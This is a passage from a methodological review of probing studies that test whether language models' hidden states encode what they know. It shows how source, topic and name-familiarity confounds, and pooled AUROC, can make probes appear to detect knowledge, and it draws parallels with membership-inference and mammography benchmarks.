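Another problem is that invented names may look odd. A model might process "Turquoise Submarine" differently because the words seldom occur together, regardless of what it knows about songs. An earlier study, *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026), addressed this by adding a middle group of obscure but real names. It tested four Bielik models, trained mainly for Polish, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. Each of four categories (athletes, cities, writers and musicians) had 42 famous names, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones, and the prompt asked who or what each was.

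A probe separated famous from invented athletes almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.99–1.00. It separated famous athletes from obscure ones just as well, even though the obscure athletes have ordinary Polish names, so odd-sounding invented names can't be the main explanation. Assuming the models had encountered neither the obscure nor the invented athletes, a probe that detected only familiarity should not have been able to tell them apart, but this one did, with AUROCs of 0.82–0.91. Some of what it detects must therefore be either a property of the invented names or a faint familiarity with the real ones.

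Brzezinka also tried a measure that needs no training. It takes the activations a₁, a₂, … of the neurons in one layer and computes each neuron's share of the total activity:

pᵢ = aᵢ² / Σⱼ aⱼ²

The sum of the squared shares of activity across neurons, Σ pᵢ², is high when a few neurons account for most of the activity and low when many neurons share it. Either this sum or the entropy of the same shares separated famous from invented athletes, with AUROCs of 0.95–0.98. Activity tended to be more concentrated for familiar names.

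The middle group can't show whether a model knows anything about the famous names, because the labels describe the names and not the model's answers. Brzezinka therefore had another language model grade five answers about each famous athlete. Under the more lenient of two grading rules, the number of athletes with all five answers correct rose from 6 of 42 for the smallest model to 33 for the largest. Even the smallest model's hidden states separated famous names from the others almost perfectly, although it got at least one answer wrong for most of the famous athletes.

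Among the famous athletes alone, probes for right and wrong answers had AUROCs from 0.58 to 0.93, depending on the model and on how many of the five answers had to be correct. These figures are hard to interpret because the highest comes from only 9 athletes with errors and 33 without, and each is the best result from dozens of layers. When Brzezinka shuffled the labels in the larger comparison of 84 names and again picked the best layer, one shuffle in twenty still produced an AUROC above about 0.72. With half as many names, chance could produce even higher AUROCs. The data are therefore consistent with a weak signal of correctness or with none.

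Brzezinka's later study replaced the two groups of real names with 1,200 real Polish entities spread evenly over ten levels of page views, plus 240 invented ones. Bielik's largest model answered correctly 6% of the time at the lowest level and 68% at the highest. A probe trained only to tell real names from invented ones predicted which real entities this model would mostly get wrong, with an AUROC of 0.76. An AUROC of that size in an ordinary experiment with known and unknown items could therefore come from familiarity alone.

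### Page views as a proxy for familiarity

Researchers can rarely count how often a name appeared in a model's training text, so they usually measure popularity by Wikipedia page views. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) compared page views with signals of familiarity inside 22 models and found an average rank correlation of 0.70. Page views therefore account for about half of the variation in the familiarity ranking (0.70² = 0.49). The correlation ranged from 0.51 in a model with half a billion parameters to 0.85 in one with 32 billion, so page views are a poorer proxy for familiarity in small models, which probing experiments often use.

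Such correlations also depend on which names the researcher includes. Testing on extreme groups makes both proxies and probes look better. In a pilot with half famous and half obscure names, Brzezinka found an average correlation of 0.75 between page views and a familiarity score. When the names were spread evenly over the whole range, no model averaged more than 0.57.

The language of the training text matters too. On the evenly spread names, the average correlation was 0.28–0.57 in models trained or adapted for Polish, but at most 0.11 in the Gemma-4 and Qwen3 models, which were not. Additional training on Polish text seems to account for much of the difference. The correlation was 0.19 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.36 in the version with this training. For a Qwen3 model, matching known and unknown items on Polish page views would do little to equalise familiarity as this probe measures it.

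The familiarity score helped predict errors by Bielik's largest model and by Qwen3-14B even after Brzezinka controlled for page views and entity type, so it contained information that page views lacked. This is a reason to measure familiarity inside the model under study when possible, although this measure may also partly reflect knowledge of the facts.

Page views are counted per subject, so every question about the same subject gets the same number. Questions about Barack Obama's birthplace and the title of his undergraduate thesis would count as perfectly matched, although a model may produce the first answer every time and the second hardly ever. Questions matched on page views can therefore involve equally famous names and still differ greatly in recall strength.

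## What happens when known and unknown items come from different datasets?

Matching on page views makes sense only if the known and unknown groups contain the same sort of question. Often they don't, because the researcher took each group from a different dataset. Trivia questions and questions from an internet forum, for example, differ in wording, length, date, style and genre. Any of these differences can then predict the label, so a probe can score well just by distinguishing the datasets.

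Suppose that a share p of the known items and a share q of the unknown items come from source A, and all the others from source B. A rule that scores every item from A 1 and every item from B 0 has an AUROC of

0.5 + (p − q)/2

The AUROC is 0.8 if A supplies 80% of the known items and 20% of the unknown ones, and 1 if A supplies all the known items and none of the unknown ones. In the second case, no source contains both known and unknown items, so they can't be compared with the source held fixed.

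Separate sources do not guarantee a high score, because the predictor must also be able to detect the source. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration of Structured Ignorance Certificates for Diagnosing Unknown Unknowns in Reasoning Models*, gave each of three classes its own source: a standard exam, questions made harder with templates, and questions that a language model had made by combining two subjects. The classifier used only four numbers, all measuring how much a model's answers differed across paraphrases of a question. It put 44.9% of the questions in the right class, against 33.3% by chance. A probe has far more information because it takes the whole hidden state as input.

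### Questions that nobody can answer

Yin, Sun and colleagues built SelfAware to test whether models recognise the limits of their knowledge (*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, 2023). They collected 2,858 candidate questions from sites such as Quora and HowStuffWorks and kept the 1,032 that three annotators all judged unanswerable. In a sample of 100, about half were subjective or philosophical, such as "How come god was born from nothingness?" Another quarter lacked a scientific consensus, and the rest were speculative questions about the future or maths problems with too many open variables.

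The 2,337 answerable questions came from three existing datasets of factual questions. The researchers tried to make the two groups similar by choosing the answerable questions closest in meaning to the unanswerable ones, as measured by a language model. This brings the topics closer together, but the groups still contain different kinds of question. For example, a question about the birth of god can only be matched with a factual question.

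As Seo and colleagues noted, such labels are the same for every model. They are also a poor guide to what a particular model knows. Yin and colleagues assumed that models could answer the answerable questions because Wikipedia contains the answers and is usually part of the training text. But GPT-4, tested on a sample of 100 questions, got only 42.64% of the answerable ones right, and an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-001, got 10.61%. Under the rule used in most probing experiments, more than half of the "known" items in SelfAware would be labeled unknown for GPT-4, and about 89% for the older model.

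Two human volunteers also sorted 100 of the questions into answerable and unanswerable in half an hour. Their average F1 score, which combines the share of unanswerable questions they found with the share of their "unanswerable" labels that were correct, was 85%, against 75% for GPT-4. Yin and colleagues interpreted the difference as a gap in self-knowledge. But the volunteers had no information about any model, so their score suggests that the label can mostly be predicted from the question alone.

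Researchers still use SelfAware. *Abstain-R1* (2026), which trains models to decline questions they can't answer, reports only the share of unanswerable questions that a model declines. This avoids comparing two sources, but a model that declined every question would score 100%.

### A classifier that counts words

Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, measured how much of the SelfAware label the words alone give away. They used TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), an old method from text search that turns a question into a list of word weights. In its basic form, the weight of a word w in a question is

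(number of times w occurs in the question) × log(N / n_w)

where N is the number of questions and n_w is the number that contain w. In a set of 600 questions, a word that occurs in all of them has a weight of zero, and a word that occurs once in a question and in only five others has a weight of log(100), or 4.6. A simple classifier then learns which words point to which label. It might learn, for instance, that "should" suggests an unanswerable question and "year" an answerable one. It ignores word order and uses nothing from the model under study.

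On 600 questions from SelfAware, half with each label, this word-count classifier had an AUROC of 0.94. Probes on the hidden states of six open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters reached about 0.995, but they could have improved on the classifier by at most 0.06.

Kamiński and colleagues then repeated the test on KUQ (Known-Unknown Questions), a dataset from *Knowledge of Knowledge* (2023). Crowd workers wrote its unknown questions, and a similarity measure matched them with known questions. The word classifier's AUROC was again 0.94. When the researchers trained it on one dataset and tested it on the other, it still scored 0.89–0.91. The classifier transferred well without access to the model because both datasets contrast factual questions with separately written puzzles and speculations. KUQ therefore has the same confound as SelfAware, and a probe's success on both datasets is weaker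 evidence than usual.

To find out whether the hidden states contained anything beyond the words, the researchers predicted each hidden state h from the question's TF-IDF weights t and kept only the remainder:

r = h − ĥ(t)

Probes trained on the remainder separated SelfAware's two groups with AUROCs of 0.81–0.92, and 0.98–0.99 on the questions that the word classifier got wrong. Some signal clearly survives the removal of what single words predict, but it may still be a signal of genre, because a question's genre doesn't depend only on its individual words. "Did we invent math or discover it?" contains no unusual words, yet any reader can tell that it isn't a trivia question, and a model that processes word order and meaning presumably can too.

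The researchers mainly wanted to know whether models represent "nobody knows this" separately from "this problem leaves something out". At first they seemed to, because probes trained on SelfAware scored only 0.46–0.57 on SUM, a set of maths problems with missing information. After the researchers removed the word component, the probes scored 0.77–0.80 on three of the six models. The result also changed with the layer and with how they measured directions in the hidden states, so they call the question unresolved. They say that removing the word component reduces the confound but can't eliminate it, and that settling the question would require a dataset whose answerable and unanswerable questions use the same vocabulary.

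Two of their other datasets use such a design. SUM pairs nearly identical maths problems, one of which has been edited to make it unsolvable. In MuSiQue, each question appears twice, once with a passage that contains the answer and once with a passage that lacks a necessary step. The word classifier failed on both, with AUROCs of 0.24 and 0.48, while the probes did well. The SUM score is below chance, probably because the classifier had often trained on a test problem's near-twin, which has the opposite label. These datasets solve the source problem, but they test whether a model detects a gap in the text it is given, not whether it has a fact in its parameters.

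### Harry Potter against invented authors

Invented subjects seem to offer a cleaner unknown group, because no model can have learned facts about people who never existed. In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) compared 96 question-and-answer pairs about the Harry Potter novels with 100 from TOFU, a dataset about 200 authors whom GPT-4 invented. They tested ten models with 2 to 14 billion parameters.

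Their method tries to cancel the effect of wording. For each question and answer, they made a second version with the names replaced, so that Harry Potter became Alex Ryden and Hogwarts became Crystal Academy. They then subtracted one hidden state from the other:

Δv = h(original) − h(renamed)

The researchers expected a known subject to shift the hidden state in a consistent direction and an unknown one to shift it in scattered directions. To test this, they split each set into ten batches, averaged the differences within each batch, and compared the directions of the ten averages. One of their measures of scatter is 1 minus the average squared cosine between these directions, which is 0 if all ten lie along one line and 1 if they are at right angles to each other. At the layer that separated the sets best, Harry Potter had the lower scatter in all ten models, with an average gap of 0.69.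 Choosing the best layer exaggerates the gap, but all eight measures they tried still separated the sets when they retested nine models at a fixed depth, 80% of the way through the network.

The labels come from the source dataset, not from the models' answers. The models answered only 4–32% of the "known" Harry Potter questions correctly. Strict marking may explain part of this, but higher accuracy doesn't go with lower scatter either. In the figures reported for each model at one layer, Gemma-2B had the lowest scatter on Harry Potter (0.21) and the lowest accuracy (4%). Qwen2.5-14B had the highest accuracy (32%), yet its scatter was higher on Harry Potter (0.52) than on TOFU (0.44). Comparing scatter between models is rough because their geometry differs, but the Qwen2.5-14B result compares two datasets within one model.

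A bigger problem is that the Harry Potter questions all concern one fictional world, in which the same few names recur. A hundred questions drawn at random from TOFU's 4,000 would cover about 80 different authors. Suppose that a model knows nothing about either set, and that replacing any name moves its hidden state by the same distance, in a direction specific to that name and at right angles to all the others. If five of the ten questions in every Harry Potter batch replace "Harry Potter", and the other five each replace a name that occurs only once, the cosine between two batch averages is 25/(25 + 5), or 0.83. The scatter is then 1 − 0.83² = 0.31. For TOFU, the scatter is 1 if no author recurs. The gap of 0.69 equals the one Peleg and colleagues found. The exact match is a coincidence of the numbers chosen here, but the calculation shows that recurring names alone could produce a gap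 of that size.

The renaming also differed. For Harry Potter, the researchers used a table of 83 names of people, places and things, while for TOFU they replaced only the authors' names. Replacing "Harry Potter" with "Alex Ryden" also swaps a familiar name for an unfamiliar one, while in TOFU both names are unfamiliar. Some of the gap may therefore be a real effect of familiarity. The results on entity recognition showed that familiarity needn't involve knowing the answers.

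Peleg and colleagues recognised that one contrast might be misleading, so they added a second set of Harry Potter questions and a set about Star Wars. Both differed from TOFU on every measure, in the same direction as before. This makes it unlikely that the result depends on a quirk of the first 96 questions. It can't rule out a quirk of TOFU, because TOFU supplies the unknown items in every comparison. If its scatter is high because it covers many authors, it will differ from any set of questions about a single fictional world, however many such sets the researchers add. The untested combinations would be more informative:

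| | One world, names recur | Many authors, names seldom recur |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Harry Potter, Star Wars | Famous real authors (not tested) |
| Unknown | An invented series of novels (not tested) | TOFU |

If scatter depends on knowledge, it should be low across the top row and high across the bottom row. If it depends on recurring names, it should be low in the left column and high in the right column. The two sets that Peleg and colleagues compared are in diagonally opposite cells, so both explanations predict the same result.

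### Famous events and recent ones

Researchers can also use a model's release date to separate known from unknown items without testing its answers. *Does This Look Familiar to You?* (Park, 2025) used "familiar" documents about well-known events, people and companies from before a model's release, and "unfamiliar" documents about unusual events, new films and scientific papers from after it. For each document, Park measured how similar each layer's hidden state was to the last layer's, and trained a small classifier on these similarities.

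Here the two groups differ in date, fame and genre. For example, only the unfamiliar group contains scientific papers, so a classifier could learn to recognise academic prose. Park acknowledges that new documents can overlap with what a model already knows, through shared people or similar events, and chose documents that seemed hard to infer from earlier knowledge. This choice may reduce the overlap, but it probably makes the groups less alike in other ways. Park did not report how well a classifier could separate the groups using the text alone.

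Park instead offers practical usefulness as evidence. Qwen3-4B-Base reached an F1 score of 78.4 on SQuAD, a reading test, after training on passages and questions that the classifier labeled unfamiliar, compared with 62.9 after training on familiar data and 71.3 after training on a random selection. On a medical exam, the choice of data made almost no difference. On one set of news summaries, familiar data did much better. Another language model, acting as judge, preferred the summaries from familiar training in 50% of comparisons and those from unfamiliar training in 8%, and rated the rest as ties. The classifier may well be useful for choosing training data for some tasks, but differences in the data's style or difficulty could produce the same benefits.

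### The same mistake in membership inference

Researchers working on membership inference ran into this problem earlier and have studied it more thoroughly. Membership inference means guessing whether a model was trained on a particular text, for instance to detect the use of copyrighted books. To test a method, researchers need texts that were in the training data (members) and texts that weren't (non-members). They seldom have a random sample of texts that the developer held back, so they usually collect non-members later from a similar source.

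Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, examined eight such test sets. For each, they built a "blind" method that used only the texts and never the model, and on all eight it beat the best published result from methods that did use a model. These are five of them. The percentages are the share of members that a method found while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members (5% for WikiMIA):

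| Test set | What gave members away | Best method using a model | Blind method |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA: Wikipedia pages on events before 2017 and after 2023 | Dates and other words | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Project Gutenberg books | Format of the preface | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| Preprints up to a cutoff and from the month after | Years of the cited papers | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| LAION-MI: image captions | Characters that a translation program never produces | 2.5% | 8.9% |
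| Preprints from two neighbouring months | Words for current topics | 2.5% | 2.7% |

Several of these giveaways survived attempts to remove them. Both groups in the Gutenberg set were restricted to books published between 1850 and 1910, but Project Gutenberg had added the non-members to its site later, when the links in its prefaces ended in ".html" instead of ".htm". Even without the prefaces, a blind method identified 16.6% of the members. The captions in LAION-MI were chosen to be hard for a classifier to tell apart on average, but Das and colleagues still found a minority that were easy to tell apart. The same could happen with SelfAware and KUQ, which also matched questions on overall similarity.

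Style can also reveal which dataset an item came from. On BookMIA, a set of excerpts from older and newer books, a classifier based on word counts separated the two with an AUROC of 0.91. It still scored 0.80 when its training and test data had no authors in common, which prevented it from using an author's habits or recurring characters.

Like a probe result that only matches its baselines, a high score on such a test set is no evidence that a method detects membership. Das and colleagues recommended dropping these test sets and using models whose developers had split the data at random before training.

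Newer test sets still have the same problem. *FiMMIA* (2025) checked several recent test sets of text and images and found severe differences between members and non-members in most of them. It recommends requiring any real method to beat the score of a method that has no access to the model. Later test sets are designed to remove the differences. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckMIABench*, use models whose developers published both the training data and copies saved partway through training. The texts a saved copy had already processed are members, the texts still to come are non-members, and both come from the same distribution. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) instead aligns the two groups on text quality, period and vocabulary. It also includes an unaligned version, so researchers can measure how much a method's score depends on the differences.

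Factual questions are harder to handle this way because a fact can appear in many texts. For rare facts, a researcher could still use Wang and colleagues' idea and compare facts that appear in the training data only before a copy of the model is saved with facts that appear only afterward. Both groups of questions could then have the same format and come from the same source.

### Two checks for a source confound

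The first check is to train a text-only classifier on the same questions and splits as the probe and report both scores. If the text-only score is high, the probe's score is weak evidence that the probe detects knowledge. A text-only score near 0.5 is evidence that the known and unknown questions don't differ much, but only in the features the classifier could use. A classifier based on word counts can miss differences in grammar or meaning, so it helps to also try one built on a separate language model. The LAION-MI result is a reason to look at the most confident predictions as well as the average.

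The second check needs no training at all. It is a table of how many items of each label come from each source. For SelfAware, the table is:

| Source | Answerable | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 1,487 | 0 |
| TriviaQA | 668 | 0 |
| HotpotQA | 182 | 0 |
| Quora, HowStuffWorks and similar sites | 0 | 1,032 |

Every row has a zero, so the source determines the label. To fix this, a researcher could drop the last row and label the other questions by whether the model under study answers them correctly. GPT-4's accuracy of 42.64% suggests that this would give plenty of known and unknown items. The researcher could then compare items within SQuAD or TriviaQA alone, so that they share a source, though not necessarily a topic.

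## How does topic imbalance distort what a probe seems to show?

Questions from a single source such as TriviaQA cover many topics, and a model rarely knows all of them equally well. If it correctly answers most geography questions but few about opera, geography will be overrepresented in the known group and opera in the unknown group. A probe can then score well by recognising the topic, as the rule that favoured science did in the table of six questions.

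### Why a model knows some topics better than others

One reason is that some topics have far more text written about them than others. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, some broad and some very narrow. An automated system checked each reference, and the researchers scored it from 0 to 1 on whether it was real and relevant. They had no access to the models' training text, so they estimated how common each topic was there from the number of works about it in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research.

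For 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, they fitted this formula to the average score on a topic:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Model size alone explained 42% of the variation in quality and the number of works another 18%. For the most and least common topics in the study, the formula gives:

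| Model size | Climate change (about 1,200,000 works) | Preventing school dropout in rural areas (32 works) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 |

Larger models do better on both topics, but the imbalance remains. If these figures are taken as the share of questions each model knows, and each topic has the same number of questions, a score based only on the topic would have an AUROC of 0.71–0.74 for all three models. The largest model in the study, DeepSeek V4 Pro, had actual scores of 0.90 and 0.43 on the two topics, which would give an AUROC of 0.76. Using a larger model is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

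The study is correlational and covers only scholarly references, so its exact numbers may not apply to trivia. It also suggests that frequency is linked to recall within a topic, so known and unknown items on the same topic can still differ in how often the facts appeared in training. The real papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled had a median of 2,419 citations, against 806 for the 405B version, so the smaller model's recall was mostly limited to the most famous papers.

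Marking answers can also create topic imbalance, because answer keys are less complete for some topics than for others. In an example from Seo and colleagues, the key lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field of work, although he also worked in mathematics and medicine.

### Pairs on the same topic and pairs on different topics

AUROC is an average over pairs of one known and one unknown item, and the two items in a pair are either on the same topic or on different ones. The overall figure, usually called the pooled AUROC, is therefore a weighted average of two others:

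pooled AUROC = w × within-topic AUROC + (1 − w) × between-topic AUROC

The weight w is the share of pairs on the same topic. If topic t has k_t known and u_t unknown items, and the totals are K and U, then

w = Σ k_t u_t / (K × U)

In the table of six questions, both questions were on the same topic in four of the nine pairs. The probe scored 2.5 points on those four, a within-topic AUROC of 0.63, and 4 points on the other five, a between-topic AUROC of 0.80. The pooled AUROC over all nine pairs is 0.72.

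Now take two topics with 1,000 questions each. The model knows 80% of the answers on the strong topic and 20% on the weak one. A score that reports only the topic, 1 for strong and 0 for weak, does as follows:

| Known item from | Unknown item from | Pairs | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong topic | Strong topic | 160,000 | 80,000 |
| Weak topic | Weak topic | 160,000 | 80,000 |
| Strong topic | Weak topic | 640,000 | 640,000 |
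| Weak topic | Strong topic | 40,000 | 0 |

Every pair within a topic is a tie, so the within-topic AUROC is 0.5. The score ranks 640,000 of the 680,000 between-topic pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.94. With w, the share of pairs within a topic, at 0.32, the pooled AUROC is 0.32 × 0.5 + 0.68 × 0.94 = 0.80. The score can't distinguish a known fact from an unknown one on either topic, yet many papers would present 0.80 as a good result.

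There is a simple rule for this kind of case. If two equally large topics have known rates of r and 1 − r, with r above one half, then w is 2r(1 − r). The topic-only score earns half a point on each of those pairs and a full point on a share r² of all pairs, so its pooled AUROC is

r(1 − r) + r² = r

Rates of 70% and 30% give 0.70, and rates of 90% and 10% give 0.90.

More topics make the pooled AUROC even less informative about single facts. With T topics of equal size, w is 1/T if every topic has the same known rate, and lower if the rates differ. With 20 such topics, at most 5% of the pairs are on the same topic, so raising the within-topic AUROC from 0.5 to 0.9 would add at most 0.02 to the pooled AUROC if the between-topic part stayed the same.

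A probe that detects knowledge should rank the known item higher even when the two items in a pair are on different topics. But a topic detector also ranks most of these pairs correctly, so results on them don't distinguish a knowledge probe from a topic detector.

### The AUC paradox in mammography

Medical researchers have measured the same effect with hospitals in place of topics. In *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography*, Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues (2023) trained a model to detect cancer in breast X-rays from an American and a British collection. Its AUROC on screening exams was 0.838 for the American collection and 0.892 for the British one, but 0.945 for the two combined. They call this higher combined score the AUC paradox (AUC is another name for AUROC).

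The combined figure can be higher than both of its parts because most of its pairs compare exams from different collections. The British collection was built to include many cancers, so 31.4% of its exams showed cancer, against 0.9% of the American ones. The test set had 590 British and 102 American exams with cancer, and 1,290 British and 11,491 American exams without. As a result, 77% of all pairs compared a British exam with cancer to an American exam without. Only 22% of pairs came from a single collection, and the AUROC on those was about 0.86, so the AUROC on the remaining pairs must have been about 0.97. The model gave British exams higher scores whether or not they showed cancer, which helped on most of the pairs from different collections.

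Tsue and colleagues then retrained the model on equal numbers of exams from each collection. In a further version they also removed diagnostic exams, which have a higher cancer rate than routine screening. These are the results on screening exams:

| Training data | American | British | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.838 | 0.892 | 0.945 |
| Equal numbers from each collection | 0.861 | 0.918 | 0.920 |
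| Equal numbers, screening exams only | 0.882 | 0.919 | 0.905 |

Each change raised the AUROC on both collections but lowered the combined AUROC. The improvements on the American collection are uncertain because it included only 102 cancers, but the drop in the combined AUROC is clear. A researcher who chose a model by its combined AUROC would have picked the one with the lowest AUROC on each collection.

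### When topics hide a real signal

Pooling can also make a good probe look bad. Imagine that a probe gives these scores to the 2,000 questions in the two-topic example:

| Topic | Known items | Unknown items |
|---|---|---|
| Strong (80% known) | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Weak (20% known) | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Within each topic, the probe ranks every pair correctly, so its within-topic AUROC is 1. Between topics, it correctly ranks only the 40,000 pairs whose known item comes from the weak topic. Its pooled AUROC is (320,000 + 40,000)/1,000,000, or 0.36, worse than chance. This could happen if the probe was trained on a model that was strong on the other topic and then tested on this model.

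The offset between topics lowers the pooled AUROC even when the model knows the same share of answers on each topic. If it knew half the answers on each, the same scores would rank only half of the between-topic pairs correctly, and the pooled AUROC would be 0.75.

Tsue and colleagues found in simulations that combining two sets of data can raise or lower the AUROC. In one case, each set had an AUROC of 0.7, with 20% positives in the first set and 80% in the second. When the model gave much higher scores to the second set, the combined AUROC was 0.85. When the set with higher scores had fewer positives, the combined AUROC was lower than the separate ones. A pooled AUROC, whether high or low, therefore isn't good evidence of whether a model has a knowledge signal.

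### Predicting Llama's errors without Llama

Seo and colleagues measured how much of a probe's success a small text model could match, and called this measure the Approximate Question-side Effect (AQE). They first had the chat version of Llama-3-8B answer questions and labelled each answer right or wrong. They trained a probe, a small three-layer neural network, to predict the label from Llama's hidden state at the start of the answer. Then they trained a network of the same design to predict the same labels from the output of sBERT, which turns a sentence into a vector representing its meaning.

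The encoder has 22.7 million parameters, about 350 times fewer than Llama. It is large enough to recognise what a question is about but too small to store many facts, and it has no access to Llama's hidden states. Its AUROC, called the AQE, estimates how well the question alone predicts Llama's errors.

The effect was largest on ParaRel, a set of 25,133 prompts in 31 domains, such as a person's field of work. Llama's known rate was close to 0 or 1 in many domains. When the test questions came from the same 15 domains as the training questions, the encoder predicted Llama's correctness with an AUROC of 0.826. The probe on Llama's own hidden states reached 0.888, only 0.06 more.

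The researchers then tested both on the other 16 groups. The encoder's AUROC fell to 0.576, so most of its success must have come from learning which groups Llama did well on. The probe's AUROC also fell, from 0.888 to 0.703. For the larger Llama-3-70B, the encoder's AUROC fell from 0.860 to 0.533 and the probe's from 0.899 to 0.687.

A topic shortcut may not explain the probe's whole drop in performance, because predicting errors on new topics is also harder. The hidden states there may differ in many ways from those in training, so a real knowledge signal might not transfer well. The researchers also chose the probe's layer by its accuracy on validation questions from the training topics, and another layer might have worked better on new ones. A probe trained on some of the new topics, with topic controlled, could find more information about knowledge than the score of 0.703 suggests.

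The 0.703 AUROC is also pooled across topics rather than measured within them. The test set contains 16 groups of questions, and most of its pairs compare items from different groups. Keeping training and test topics apart prevents the probe from memorising the test topics' known rates, but the probe may still score some new topics higher than others, which can raise or lower the pooled AUROC.

### Does the difference measure self-awareness?

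Seo and colleagues go a step further and subtract the encoder's score from the probe's. They assume that the two kinds of information in a hidden state, about the question and about the model, add up:

AUROC(question and model) ≈ AUROC(question) + AUROC(model)

The difference between the probe and the encoder would then estimate the model's self-awareness. These are the results for Llama-3-8B on three datasets. The last column is the difference as a share of the most it could have been, given that an AUROC can't exceed 1:

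| Dataset | Test topics | Encoder | Probe | Difference | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | Same as training | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.06 | 35% |
| ParaRel | New | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.13 | 30% |
| Mintaka | Same as training | 0.641 | 0.757 | 0.12 | 32% |
| Mintaka | New | 0.616 | 0.728 | 0.11 | 29% |
| Explain | Same as training | 0.694 | 0.847 | 0.15 | 50% |
| Explain | New | 0.619 | 0.686 | 0.07 | 17% |

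The Mintaka rows exclude yes-or-no and numerical questions, because the chance of guessing them differs from that of other questions.

The sum can't be taken literally, because useless information has an AUROC of 0.5, so two useless parts would add up to a perfect score of 1. The difference still measures how much the probe adds to the encoder, but that amount depends on how well the encoder already does.

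Suppose a probe in the two-topic example has a modest knowledge signal, with a within-topic AUROC of 0.7, and also scores every question on the strong topic higher than any on the weak topic. Its pooled AUROC is 0.32 × 0.7 + 0.68 × 0.94, or 0.86, which is 0.06 above the topic-only score. If the model instead knew half the answers on each topic, the topic-only score would fall to 0.5. A probe with the same knowledge signal that did not favor either topic would then have an AUROC of 0.7, which is 0.20 above the topic-only score. The knowledge signal is equally strong in both cases, but the gain over the topic-only score is three times as large in the second.

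Seo and colleagues interpret the wider gap on refined datasets as a sign that probes rely more on information about the model when the question provides fewer clues. But the scale alone could explain the wider gap in the ParaRel figures. On new topics, the gap rose from 0.06 to 0.13 but fell slightly as a share of the possible gain, although that share corrects only roughly for scale.

The researchers also describe the subtraction as a special case of Shapley analysis, a method for dividing a result among its contributors. With two contributors, the Shapley value of each is the average of what it adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes second. Calculating that here would require a score based only on information about the model, and nobody knows how to extract that information separately from a hidden state. The subtraction measures only what the model's information adds when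 it comes second, so anything it shares with the question's information is credited to the question.

The small encoder may also miss information about the question that Llama represents. A large model might represent an obscure name as a medieval poet's, while the encoder represents it only as a name. If Llama does badly on medieval poets, its probe can use this information to predict errors. This advantage over the encoder would remain after the subtraction and be mistaken for self-awareness, although any other large model could have made the same prediction.

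### Why the gap shrinks on Explain

Seo and colleagues built the Explain dataset. Every prompt is "Please give me an explanation about" followed by a name, such as Winston Churchill or the Battle of Gettysburg. Another language model judges the answer and marks it false if it contains any factual error. Seo and colleagues trained probes and encoders on books, films, music and sports, then tested them on the new topics of history, geography, politics and video games.

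The gap between the probe and the encoder on Explain was the largest in the table with familiar topics but the smallest with new ones. The encoder's score fell by 0.08 on the new topics, and the probe's fell by twice as much. Much of the probe's advantage must therefore have come from information that was useful only on the training topics, so the large gap on familiar topics is weaker evidence of self-awareness than it might seem.

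One possible explanation is that the probe learned finer topics than the eight in the dataset. The prompts differ only in the name, so a classifier must recognise something about the particular book to predict more than the average for books. Llama can probably tell a recent bestseller from a nineteenth-century Russian novel more reliably than the encoder can. If its known rates differ between these kinds of book, a probe can learn them as it would those of broader topics. This would also produce a within-topic AUROC above 0.5 if the researcher treated books as a single topic. Dividing the dataset into finer topics would reduce the problem but leave fewer pairs in each.

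The labels are also unusual because they can depend on the length of an answer. An answer that makes 20 claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, has only a 36% chance of containing no error. A model could know a great deal about a subject and still get the label "unknown" because it wrote a longer answer. If the length of its answers varies by topic, a probe could predict some of the labels from the topic. Seo and colleagues conclude that methods based on hidden states generalise poorly to long answers, but this result may depend partly on how they defined a correct long answer.

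### A direction that points towards the topic

Topic imbalance also changes the direction a probe learns, which researchers often use to explain or steer a model. The effect is easiest to calculate for a simple probe whose direction is the average hidden state of the known items minus that of the unknown ones.

Suppose that each topic has its own average hidden state, m_A for the strong topic and m_B for the weak one, and that knowing the answer adds the same vector d on either topic. Let p be the share of known items that come from the strong topic and q the share of unknown items that do. The probe's direction is then

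μ(known) − μ(unknown) = d + (p − q)(m_A − m_B)

In the two-topic example, p is 0.8 and q is 0.2, so the direction is the knowledge vector d plus 0.6 times the topic difference m_A − m_B. The difference between topics is usually much larger than the difference due to knowledge. If m_A − m_B is five times as long as d and at right angles to it, the topic part of the direction is three times as long as the knowledge part, and the direction lies 72 degrees away from d. Changing a question's topic then moves its score 15 times as far as changing whether the model knows the answer. The topic term disappears only if p equals q, which is the reason to balance topics.

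Training a probe's weights to minimise errors can reduce this problem, but it does not penalise the probe for relying on topic. In the two-topic example, the chance of a correct answer is 80% for questions on the strong topic, compared with an average of 50% over both topics. Unless the knowledge signal is perfect, the most accurate predictor will therefore use the topic as well.

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how such correlations affect probes and sparse autoencoders. They generated 382,884 sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). This let them control how often two properties occurred together, for example by giving most science sentences a positive sentiment. They trained probes and autoencoders on the hidden states of two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and checked how closely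 each output followed the true property on test sentences.

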